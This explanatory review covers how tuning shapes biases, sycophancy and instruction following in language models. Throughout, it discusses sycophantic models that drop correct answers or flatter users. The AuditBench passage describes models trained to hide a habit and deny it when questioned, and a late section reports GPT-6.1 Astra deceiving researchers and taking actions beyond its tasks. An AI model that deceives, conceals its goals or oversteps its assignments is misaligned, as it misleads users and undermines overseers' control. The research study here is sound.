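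To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and measured the distances between the models. When they grouped the models by base model, the average distance was 1.18 within groups and 1.33 between them, a difference of about 12%. When they grouped them by tuning data, the distances were 1.24 and 1.28, a difference of about 4%. The base model therefore mattered more. But the base-model grouping scored only 0.10 on a standard measure of separation, where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are perfectly separate. The study's conclusion that pretraining is the main cause of these biases is rather strong for groups that overlap this much. In a finer analysis with separate scores for individual scenarios, grouping by tuning data also did better than chance.

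T5 and OLMo differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, so this experiment can't show that the text was responsible. A second comparison partly addresses this problem by using two base models that are much more alike, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. It tested six models that other groups had made by fully fine-tuning one or the other, and these six also grouped by base model.

Even so, the result doesn't prove that the biases existed before tuning. Both base models scored close to zero on belief bias. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves a "latent" bias that tuning makes visible, but two different networks could also learn different things from the same examples. Either way, the bias would show only after tuning, and its direction would depend on the base model.

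Bias scores also vary with the random seed, which is another reason for caution. OLMo's three runs on its own data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, although accuracy on MMLU stayed within a point. Averaging over seeds helped, but the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). Flan-T5's belief bias was 0.50 in the original model but 0.10 in the retrained version. The researchers used LoRA and a small sample of Flan to save computing power, which may explain some of the difference. The 2023 scores all came from single released models, so the size of any one increase there is also uncertain.

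### Bias about groups of people

The 32 biases in the same experiment include social biases such as stereotyping and in-group bias (favouring members of one's own group). After tuning, stereotyping scores were close to zero in nearly every run, while in-group bias scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.71. These scores were all measured after tuning, so they don't show whether tuning raised or lowered either bias.

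Fuentes and Mueller (2026) compared base and tuned models in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, examining both the models' answers and their internals. They gave Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models work questions from 20 occupations, each followed by a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman", to test whether the remark changed the models' estimate of the user's expertise.

To measure this, they recorded the model's internal activations on sentences from self-described experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and from novices, then subtracted the novice average from the expert average. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space, and a new prompt's expertise score is how far its activations lie along that direction. Adding the direction to the activations raised the reading level of the models' writing, and subtracting it lowered the level.

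Tuning generally raised the expertise scores without substantially changing the order of the demographic groups. One exception was Gemma 2 9B, whose scores for users who said they were white fell after tuning. The reading level of the answers was fairly stable across race and gender in both base and tuned models. But after tuning, the models began giving simpler answers to people who said they had a low income. On this evidence, tuning left most of the internal associations in place and created at least one visible difference in treatment.

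The internal differences are hard to weigh. The order of the groups varied between models and didn't consistently match familiar prejudices. Gemma 2 9B, for example, gave high expertise scores to low-income, Black and Hispanic users. The paper's text also describes race and gender differences in expertise scores that are labeled not significant in a figure caption. In a separate hiring test, the tuned models accepted candidates at similar rates whatever race or gender their names suggested. But with 111 résumés per group, the margin of error was up to nine points either way, so the test could have detected only a large bias.

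Efforts to reduce social bias don't necessarily affect cognitive bias. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to avoid social biases, but Itzhak and colleagues found in 2023 that it had the strongest decoy effect of any model they tested. Similarly, the InstructGPT paper found no improvement in social bias, but we can't infer from this how tuning affects other kinds of bias.

### Misleading hints

The strongest claim that tuning creates a bias concerns misleading cues in the prompt. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* tested base and tuned models from five families with seven kinds of cue. These include the cues described earlier, such as a user's suggested answer, as well as a misleading argument and a fake earlier reply in which the model chose the wrong answer. A question counts as a "flip" if the model answers it correctly without the cue but gives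 the cue's wrong answer when the cue is present.

In four families, the base model flipped 0.2% to 4% as many times as the tuned model. Qwen was the exception, with about one and a half times as many flips in the base model as in the tuned one. The study concludes that alignment tuning largely shapes this susceptibility.

However, a model can only flip on questions it gets right without the cue, and the base models got far fewer right. The paper's appendix lets us correct for this. In the table below, "usable items" are questions the model got right without the cue and then, with the cue, either kept its answer or switched to the cue's answer.

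| Family | Flips, base | Flips, tuned | Usable items, base | Usable items, tuned | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,953 | 3,173 | 12,686 | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,222 | 3,987 | 16,458 | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,626 | 1,437 | 11,290 | 6.6% | 49.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,146 | 3,707 | 11,046 | 7.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 10,248 | 15,583 | 54.4% | 23.6% |

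The raw counts exaggerate the gap in the first four families by a factor of three to eight. Going by the counts, tuned Mistral gave in 59 times as often as its base model. Going by the rates, it gave in about eight times as often. That is still a large difference. (These rates leave out items on which the cue pushed the model to some third answer. Counting those too, the study puts OLMo 2's base model at 5.3%.)

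A bigger problem is that the base models may not have been answering the questions properly. On MMLU questions, Llama's base model had only 24% as many usable items as the tuned version. Yet in the calibration comparison described earlier, the same base model scored 62.8% on MMLU and the tuned one 69.1%. The prompts here asked for a single letter, and the most likely explanation for the shortfall is that this format failed to draw out the base model's knowledge. A model that tends to give the same letter whatever the question will sometimes be right by luck, and it will then appear unaffected by any cue. The paper notes that most base models rarely gave a recognisable answer after a misleading argument. OLMo 2's base model had no usable items for that cue, which its tuned version followed 78% of the time. *Many Biases, One Circuit* found that most base models do follow cues in plain text.

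The study also looked for the bias inside the models. For each cue, the researchers averaged the activations at the last token of the prompts on which the model flipped, did the same for those on which it resisted, and took the difference:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}} \rVert}$$

Here each $\mu$ is an average activation vector, and dividing by the length makes $d$ a unit vector. Subtracting a multiple of $d$ while a tuned model chose its answer corrected from 7% of the flips in Llama to 20% in Qwen. The researchers chose the multiple so that the model kept at least 90% of the answers it already had right. Subtracting a random vector of the same size corrected fewer than 5%. The direction therefore affects whether a model gives in, but it can't be the whole mechanism, because removing it leaves most of the errors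 in place.

To see whether the base models had the same direction, the researchers gave them the prompts on which the tuned models had either changed their answers or resisted the cue, and tested whether the base models' activations could be used to distinguish the two groups. In the four model families other than Qwen, this worked only slightly better with the cue in the prompt than without it. The evidence was clearest for a user's suggested answer, the cue most like an instruction.

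### An answer in the prompt and an objection in conversation

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers have been using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. A model can defer to a claim in the user's question, or it can abandon its answer when the user objects.

They also point out that flip rates mix up two quantities. The first is the model's lead, which is how much more probable it makes its own answer than the suggested one, on a logarithmic scale. The second is the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces that lead:

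$$\text{lead} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer}), \qquad \text{push} = \text{lead}_{\text{before}} - \text{lead}_{\text{after}}$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1, which makes its own answer 2.7 times as probable as the alternative, and a tuned model has a lead of 5, which makes its answer 148 times as probable. A suggestion with a push of 2 changes the base model's answer but not the tuned model's, although it influences both equally.

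In 13 versions of open models, tuning increased the typical lead by a factor of roughly two to twenty. Every base model already responded to claims in the prompt, and responded more to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the same claim had the larger effect in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. Merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of this response isn't deference.

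The results were different in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. Every tuned model gave up correct answers more often than its base model, even when both had started with equal confidence. When the user named an alternative answer instead, tuned models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion was in the original prompt. Most tuned models gave up high-confidence answers almost as readily as low-confidence ones, so they were complying with the user more than reassessing their answers.

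This distinction explains part of the disagreement, because early studies that found sycophancy in base models mostly put the user's opinion in the prompt, while studies that attributed it to tuning often had the user object afterwards. But the distinction doesn't explain the low flip rates in the study of seven cues, which also put most of its cues in the prompt. Yao and colleagues found that when the claim was in the prompt, tuned models flipped less often than their base models, because the tuned models had larger leads. The two studies reached opposite results even though they used several of the same models. Yao's figures for base models are probably more reliable, because the prompts ended with "Answer:" and the researchers checked that the models went on to write the letter they had ranked first.

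### Which stage adds what

Preference training is the stage of tuning usually suspected of adding to sycophancy, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring three open models after each stage of training. SycEval counts how often a model drops a correct answer on maths or medicine when the user argues back. Perez and colleagues' opinion test measures how often a model sides with the user's stated views on politics, philosophy or language research, not the model's own political leanings. A neutral model would score 50%. ELEPHANT measures flattery in personal advice, such as accepting the user's version of a quarrel.

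| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
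| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The tuned models gave up correct answers less often than their base models but agreed with opinions and flattered users more. Most of the rise in flattery came by the end of SFT. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by about four points on average. Base models have high SycEval scores, whereas Yao found that they mostly keep their answers when challenged. This may be because SycEval's users offer reasons and citations, while Yao's simplest objection includes neither.

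The choice of comparison matters here too. SmolLM3 had a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and SFT, after which it scored only 24.5% on SycEval. SFT more than doubled the mid-trained model's score, though it looks harmless when compared with the base model's 65.9%.

Preference training can still make sycophancy worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that it does so when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring ones. A simple case shows why. Suppose the model has two possible replies, one that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. The RLHF objective given earlier is at its maximum when:

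$$\frac{\pi(\text{agree})}{\pi(\text{correct})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{agree})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})} \times e^{(r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}})/\beta}$$

If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction, and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model agrees 54% of the time. If the reward model scores correction one point higher instead, the trained model agrees about 14% of the time. The reward multiplies the starting model's existing tendency, so in this idealised setting preference training can't produce a reply that has zero probability under the starting model. Whether preference training helps or harms depends on what people rewarded, which fits the mixed results in the table.

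Yang's results don't entirely rule out human preferences as a source of the bias, either. Other language models that had been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data for these three models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

### Where the base model ends

The term "base model" has the same problem, because some developers now include instruction-like data well before the stage they call tuning. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 saved versions. They gave each version a short moral story, inserted a verdict as though the model had already given it, and had the user disagree. They then measured how much more often the model changed the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

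For OLMo 3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps when the developers introduced data containing instructions. This happened during mid-training, so comparing the finished base model with the tuned one would make the effect look "already learned". In Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, the difference stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 10 points to 27. K2-Horizon gave in readily from its earliest public version. Across 29 of the models, post-training typically changed how much a model gave in by 11 points, in either direction.

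Qwen's odd result on the seven cues may have a similar cause. Its developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Its base model may therefore have learned to behave like a tuned one, though nobody has tested this explanation.

Huang and Cai found that many base models give in to objections, which conflicts with Yao's finding. One possible reason is that Huang and Cai inserted the first verdict themselves, and a model may give up an answer more easily if it didn't already favour it. They also used moral judgements for their main test, whereas Yao used questions with a known answer.

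Their other main result is that the questions on which a base model gave in barely predicted those on which the released model did, once they had accounted for verdicts that changed without any pressure. In the usual pipelines, most of the final pattern was in place after DPO. Two models tuned from the same Llama base by different organisations could therefore give in on quite different questions. In one story, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the inserted verdict, the probability that Hermes 3 would change it rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own tuned model, the probability rose only from 49% to 60%.

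This is another reason to doubt that the study of seven cues showed little bias inside base models. The study tested whether a base model's activations could predict which questions the *tuned* model would give in on. If tuning largely determines which questions those are, a base model could be just as easy to sway on other questions, and the test could still miss it.

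## Why can further training make a model ignore instructions?

Further training can make a model ignore instructions because the model learns the style of the new examples as well as their content, then uses that style even when the user asks for something else. In the InstructGPT experiment, the original tuning made the model follow more instructions. Instruction following declines most clearly when someone later trains a finished assistant on a narrow task. Training a model to reason at length may also weaken its instruction following, but that evidence is harder to interpret because models tend to break more instructions even when a prompt merely asks them to think first.

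### Fine-tuning on a narrow set of facts

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: SmolLM3, Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini. One set of facts came from technical documents about energy and engineering, and the other from biomedical articles that appeared after the models' release. Each set had 9,600 question-answer pairs for training. They fine-tuned each model on each set separately, then compared the six fine-tuned models with the originals.

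The fine-tuned models answered about 15 percentage points more of the test questions about the new facts. They also did much worse at almost everything else:

| Test | Average change (points) | Range across the six models | Typical response, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | −44.9 | −61.7 to −33.3 | 190 → 20 words |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −36.0 | −70.0 to −15.6 | 122 → 54 words |
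| HumanEval+ (code) | −30.5 | −51.6 to −6.2 | 46 → 23 words |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | −45.0 to −5.0 | 242 → 42 words |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | −0.4 | −2.1 to +2.8 | No written response |

The largest drop in IFEval score, from 71% to 9%, was in SmolLM3 after training on the biomedical articles, though its score on the new questions rose by 21 points.

MMLU scores barely changed because the researchers counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the model never had to write anything. The small change suggests that the models kept most of their general knowledge and that the damage was mainly to how they wrote responses. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of responses in which the scoring program could find no answer rose from 6% to 45%, so many of the apparent reasoning errors were failures to use the expected format. Some of the other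 losses may reflect reduced ability, since a model that needs 242 words to work through a maths problem may not be able to solve it in 42.

### A letter that became one sentence

One IFEval prompt asks for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, urging them to vote. The original SmolLM3 wrote 155 words without a capital letter. After fine-tuning on the biomedical articles, its whole response was "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." This barely resembles a letter, and the capital P breaks the lowercase rule.

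Further training makes a model's responses resemble the training data. The answers in the fine-tuning sets averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. Training on thousands of short factual answers made short, direct responses more likely, even to requests for letters, proofs and code, because the same weights produce every response. Shi and colleagues propose this as the main cause of the damage to instruction following.

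The researchers compared 60 fine-tuned models, made with ten training methods, and found that the models whose responses had shortened most had usually lost the most accuracy. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if the orderings matched exactly, was 0.77 for IFEval and 0.84 for BIG-Bench Hard.

But length alone can't explain the losses. The models' pass rate fell by only 11 points on instructions about length, where writing too little should do the most harm, compared with 55 or more on instructions about things like formats and required openings or endings. On questions that the original model had answered correctly, the fine-tuned models failed less than 20% of the time when their response was within 25% of the original's length. They failed much more often when it was far shorter or far longer. So the further a response departs from what the original model would have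 written, the more likely it is to fail. Most departures were towards shorter responses because the training answers were short.

Training a model on a different kind of data can make it ignore instructions it used to follow. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama chat models to answer questions about images, using a popular dataset that never specifies an output format. They then tested the models on text tasks, such as labelling a film review with only the word "positive" or "negative". Before the image training, one model replied "positive". Afterwards, it replied "The sentiment of the movie review is positive", which has the right label but breaks the instruction.

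The scoring penalised those extra words. For the response "The movie review is positive", the scorer drops "the", leaving four words, of which one is correct. Precision, the share of the response that is correct, is 0.25. Recall, the share of the correct answer that appears in the response, is 1. The score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.4$$

In some versions of the test, the instructions replaced the labels with meaningless words ("foo" for a positive review) or swapped them ("negative" for a positive review). These versions test whether a model follows the instruction when its usual answer would be wrong. Both models' average scores across the three versions fell after the image training.

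Shiono and colleagues tested whether the lack of format instructions was responsible by making two sets of 5,000 examples from the same images. One set included instructions such as "answer in lowercase" and answers meant to follow them, and the other had neither. Models trained on the first set followed instructions better than models trained on the second. The same was true when the researchers replaced the images with written captions, so the images weren't the cause. Adding the first set to the popular dataset, where it made up about 3% of the total, also reduced the loss of instruction-following ability. For the newer Llama model, recall hardly changed (66.9% without the added examples and 67.4% with them), so the model must have improved mostly by leaving out unwanted words.

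The data preparation was fairly lenient. When the researchers checked 100 of the examples with format instructions, only 83 of the answers followed them. The test is also narrow, since choosing the right label is only a small part of following instructions.

### Replaying the model's own answers

Shi and colleagues' remedy, also called InstructReplay, doesn't require anyone to write new answers. Before fine-tuning, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions once, covering instruction following, academic questions, maths, code and translation. During fine-tuning, each batch contains as many of these saved answers as new facts. The loss has one term for each:

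$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(r,z)}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The first term is the usual SFT loss on the new facts, averaged over the tokens of each answer. In the second, $r$ is a general instruction, $z$ is the original model's saved answer to it, and $|z|$ is that answer's length in tokens. The original model's next-token probabilities are $p_0$, and those of the model in training are $p_\theta$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over all the saved answers. The researchers set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.25.

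At each position in a saved answer, the second term raises or lowers a token's score in proportion to the difference between the two models' probabilities for that token. Suppose the original model gives "dear" a probability of 0.9 as the first word of the lowercase letter, and fine-tuning has reduced this to 0.2. The term then raises the score of "dear" in proportion to the gap of 0.7, and this effect disappears once the two models agree. The term has no direct effect on text outside the saved answers, so the choice of text largely determines which behaviour the training preserves.

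Kaplan and colleagues also included a KL term in the self-distillation they used to counter the loss of facts, but they applied it to the fine-tuning data itself. Shi and colleagues tried applying the term to similar data, as well as in several other places. The average decline in the table below covers all five benchmarks and counts any improvement as zero.

| What the extra term covers | IFEval change (points) | Average decline (points) | Gain on new facts (points) |
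|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard fine-tuning) | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Answers about the new facts | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Text the original model wrote without a prompt | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| General instructions, with the dataset's answers | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| General instructions, with the model's own answers, matching only the saved tokens | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| General instructions, with the model's own answers, matching all probabilities (InstructReplay) | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

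InstructReplay reduced the average decline from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned as many new facts as before. In the example above, the fine-tuned SmolLM3 again wrote a proper letter in lowercase, this time 195 words long.

Applying the term to the answers about new facts hardly helped with instruction following, perhaps because those answers contain so few examples of it. This version also covered only about a tenth as many token positions as InstructReplay, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison between InstructReplay and unprompted text is fairer because both used exactly the same number of tokens, and InstructReplay lost less in all six cases.

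With the same loss, replaying the dataset's answers caused more than twice as large a decline as replaying the model's own answers to the same instructions. SmolLM3 was affected most, losing 18 points on MMLU after training on one set of new facts and 12 after the other. Many of the dataset's answers began with an empty block of reasoning, but removing these blocks didn't restore the MMLU scores, and the researchers could not identify the cause.

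LoRA was a poor substitute for replay. It cut the average decline to 13.7 points, but it also cut the gain on new facts from 15.2 points to 5.1.

The remedy may be less complete than it appears in the table. The replayed instructions were similar in kind to the benchmarks, so the results don't show whether InstructReplay would protect behaviour missing from the replay data, such as refusing dangerous requests. All the models were small, and training lasted only 300 steps. InstructReplay also lowered MMLU scores slightly more than standard fine-tuning did, with an average change of −1.3 points. The main result is probably not due to a lucky seed, because InstructReplay still beat the two strongest alternatives in 35 of 36 comparisons when the researchers repeated the training.

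### Further training that did little harm

Some narrowly trained models keep nearly all of their ability to follow instructions. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave language models hidden habits, such as promoting themselves, so that other researchers could practise finding them. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 documents about a fictional assistant with one such habit. They then trained it on responses marked as good or bad, to make it deny the habit when questioned.

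To check for side effects, the researchers tested three of the resulting models on four instruction-following benchmarks, including IFEval and IFBench. On average, the models kept 95.4% of the original assistant's performance. By comparison, SmolLM3 kept only about an eighth of its IFEval score after training on biomedical facts.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not test why the loss was so small. They used LoRA on models with about twenty times as many parameters as those in the InstructReplay study. Their training texts were also very different, and included ordinary chat responses in the second stage. LoRA alone is unlikely to explain the result, given how much the small models lost with it. The 95.4% is an average over three models and four tests, so the loss on a single model or test could be larger. Among models that other researchers tuned on tables, some IFEval scores rose and others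 fell.

The three models also sometimes made up facts they couldn't have known, such as the fictional assistant's parameter count, or wandered off topic. The researchers considered these faults within the range they would expect from narrow fine-tuning.

Some earlier versions of the models would finish an answer and then write the user's next message too. In the worst case, this happened in 66.3% of responses to a set of test prompts. The researchers found that the training data mistakenly included real user messages among the responses marked as good, which had taught the models to write them. Correcting the data and training again reduced the rate to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms. A developer who blamed fine-tuning in general might have missed this easily fixed mistake.

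### Training for reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, but users may want a short final answer in a particular format. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test of how often the models give such an answer.

MathIF has 420 maths problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions. Each comes with one, two or three constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, answering in Chinese or ending with an exact phrase. A response passes only if it meets every constraint, whether or not the maths is right. Qwen3-14B did best of the 23 reasoning models tested, passing on 50.71% of the problems. That score is low partly because two-thirds of the problems had more than one constraint. On average, Qwen3-14B met 67% of the constraints in a problem.

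A low score doesn't show that reasoning training made a model worse at following instructions, because the model might have been just as bad before. Fu and colleagues therefore trained four Qwen models themselves. In one version, the models imitated 18,000 correct solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. In others, they learned by reinforcement learning, with or without the imitation stage first. The table shows the share of MathIF problems on which each model met every constraint.

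| Starting model | Before | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only | Reinforcement learning with a format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

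Scores fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons. But three of the four models started at or below 10%, and none of them lost more than nine of the 420 problems, which could easily be due to chance. Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly got worse, passing 67 problems before training and 32 after imitation and reinforcement learning. Over the same training, its average score on maths benchmarks rose from 14% to 33%.

The format reward was a small bonus for putting the reasoning between special markers. Although it didn't reward following the user's constraints, Qwen2.5-7B lost much less of its ability to follow instructions when trained with it, and Qwen2.5-1.5B improved slightly. The size of the loss therefore depends on what the reward covers.

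The starting models also appear to be base models rather than finished assistants, which would explain their very low scores. If so, the experiment tests whether reasoning training weakens a base model's already limited ability to follow instructions, but doesn't directly test whether it would undo the effects of instruction tuning.

### Does long reasoning crowd out the instruction?

Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought puts too much text between the user's constraint and the final answer, so the model gives the constraint less weight. They found that models broke more constraints when their reasoning was longer. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because harder problems usually need longer reasoning, and the models also followed fewer constraints on harder problems.

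Two experiments test the explanation more directly. In the first, the researchers kept one small model reasoning for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints it met. In the second, they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met every constraint on 59% of the problems, up from 44%, but its maths accuracy fell from 70% to 64%. Since the reminder helped this much, the model could evidently follow many of the constraints it had been breaking.

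The researchers also continued the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on response length. Before this extra training, the model met every constraint on 17% of problems and scored 36% in maths. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the share of problems on which it met every constraint rose to 19%, but its maths score fell to 29%. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the share fell from 17% to 14%, and the maths score rose from 36% to 40%. These changes fit the explanation, but the model met every constraint on only eight more problems with the shorter limit and twelve fewer with the longer one.

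If long reasoning is enough to make a model overlook constraints, the problem should also appear without further training. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by prompting existing models to reason step by step before answering. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models followed fewer instructions. Llama 3 8B fell the most, from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Mixtral improved from 53.0% to 56.4%.

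Li and colleagues read the responses and found that reasoning helped with some instructions and hurt with others. It helped models produce valid JSON or use the letter q at least six times. But models that reasoned sometimes focused on the content and ignored a word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke the rules, such as an English translation in a response meant to contain no English. Li and colleagues also measured attention and found that models gave less weight to the words of the constraint when they wrote an answer after reasoning. This supports the idea that models lose track of the constraint, though the fall in attention might accompany the failure without causing it.

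The researchers recovered some of the loss without retraining the models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.6% without step-by-step reasoning and 57.7% with it. When the researchers had it check and revise its response, its score rose to 74.3%. The same method lowered the scores of some of the smallest models.

The study also compared a few reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%. On a test with more complex instructions, they scored 71.1% and 71.2%. The two models differ in their training, so this comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of reasoning training, but Li and colleagues warn that other parts of the training may differ too. Any loss was small, at least for this large model. The much larger falls in small models came from a change of prompt, so a reasoning model's low score on MathIF can't be attributed to its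 training alone.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user might also want to control the chain of thought, for example by asking the model to reason in French so that a French speaker can check it. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions with such instructions, then tested them with the same instructions for the final answer. On average, the models followed the instructions in 57.3% of final answers but only 15.6% of reasoning texts.

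The results varied greatly with the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model ever wrote its reasoning in JSON or all capitals when asked. When told to use fewer than five words to reason about 10 + 5, DeepSeek-R1 started by discussing the request and soon exceeded the limit, though its final answer, 15, was correct.

*ReasonIF* measures a different failure from MathIF, since a model can reason in the wrong format and still give a final answer that meets every constraint. It also does not show that reasoning training made models worse at following instructions, because an ordinary assistant has no separate reasoning text to compare. The developers may have trained their models to follow instructions about answers but given them few examples of instructions about reasoning. When Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on such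 examples, its success rate rose from 11% to 27%.

*RAIN-Merging* (2026) describes reasoning models as often being in tension with strict instruction following. It combines a reasoning model's weights with those of an instruction-tuned model while preserving the format of the first model's reasoning. This requires no further gradient training, so it avoids another training stage that might have its own side effects.

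*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes a way to improve how well models follow instructions in their reasoning text. An editor, which can be a program or another language model, finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and supplies a short correction. The model trains on that correction instead of on a whole new chain of thought. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one reward to the whole response, which doesn't identify where the model went wrong. The edits improved instruction following in the reasoning and largely preserved the model's other skills. This fits the InstructReplay results, in which models lost less when training kept them close to what they would have written anyway.

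These remedies suggest that the conflict between reasoning and instruction following can be reduced. MathIF's best score, 50.71%, comes from a 2025 model, so it isn't a reliable estimate for current models.

### A frontier model that exceeded its instructions

Failures to follow instructions can still hold up the release of a leading model. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

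A program that checks for commas or capital letters wouldn't detect this kind of failure, because an assistant can write a letter entirely in lowercase, as instructed, and then send it without permission. The consequences also grow as models do more work without supervision, and Gangwar reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working unsupervised.

The cause in GPT-6.1 Astra's training is not public. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might have rewarded the model for finishing a job by any available means, but that is still a guess, and the experiments above on small models can't confirm it. The problem didn't delay OpenAI's next model for long. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), that model's safety report, appeared on 17 November, seven weeks after the company shelved Astra.

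## Which other abilities does instruction tuning cost?

Instruction tuning can make a model worse at translation, reading comprehension and choosing at random, and it usually makes the model overconfident. Researchers call the loss of other abilities the alignment tax. In most measurements, this loss is smaller than the gain from tuning, and developers can often recover part of it. Some abilities that seem lost are still in the model and return with a better prompt or a little extra training.

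### InstructGPT's benchmark losses

Ouyang and colleagues made the first detailed measurements of the tax. They wanted to keep it low, because a high tax gives people a reason to prefer unaligned models that do better on the affected tasks. These are their scores for the models with 175 billion parameters:

| Test | Examples in the prompt? | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
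| SQuADv2 (reading) | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
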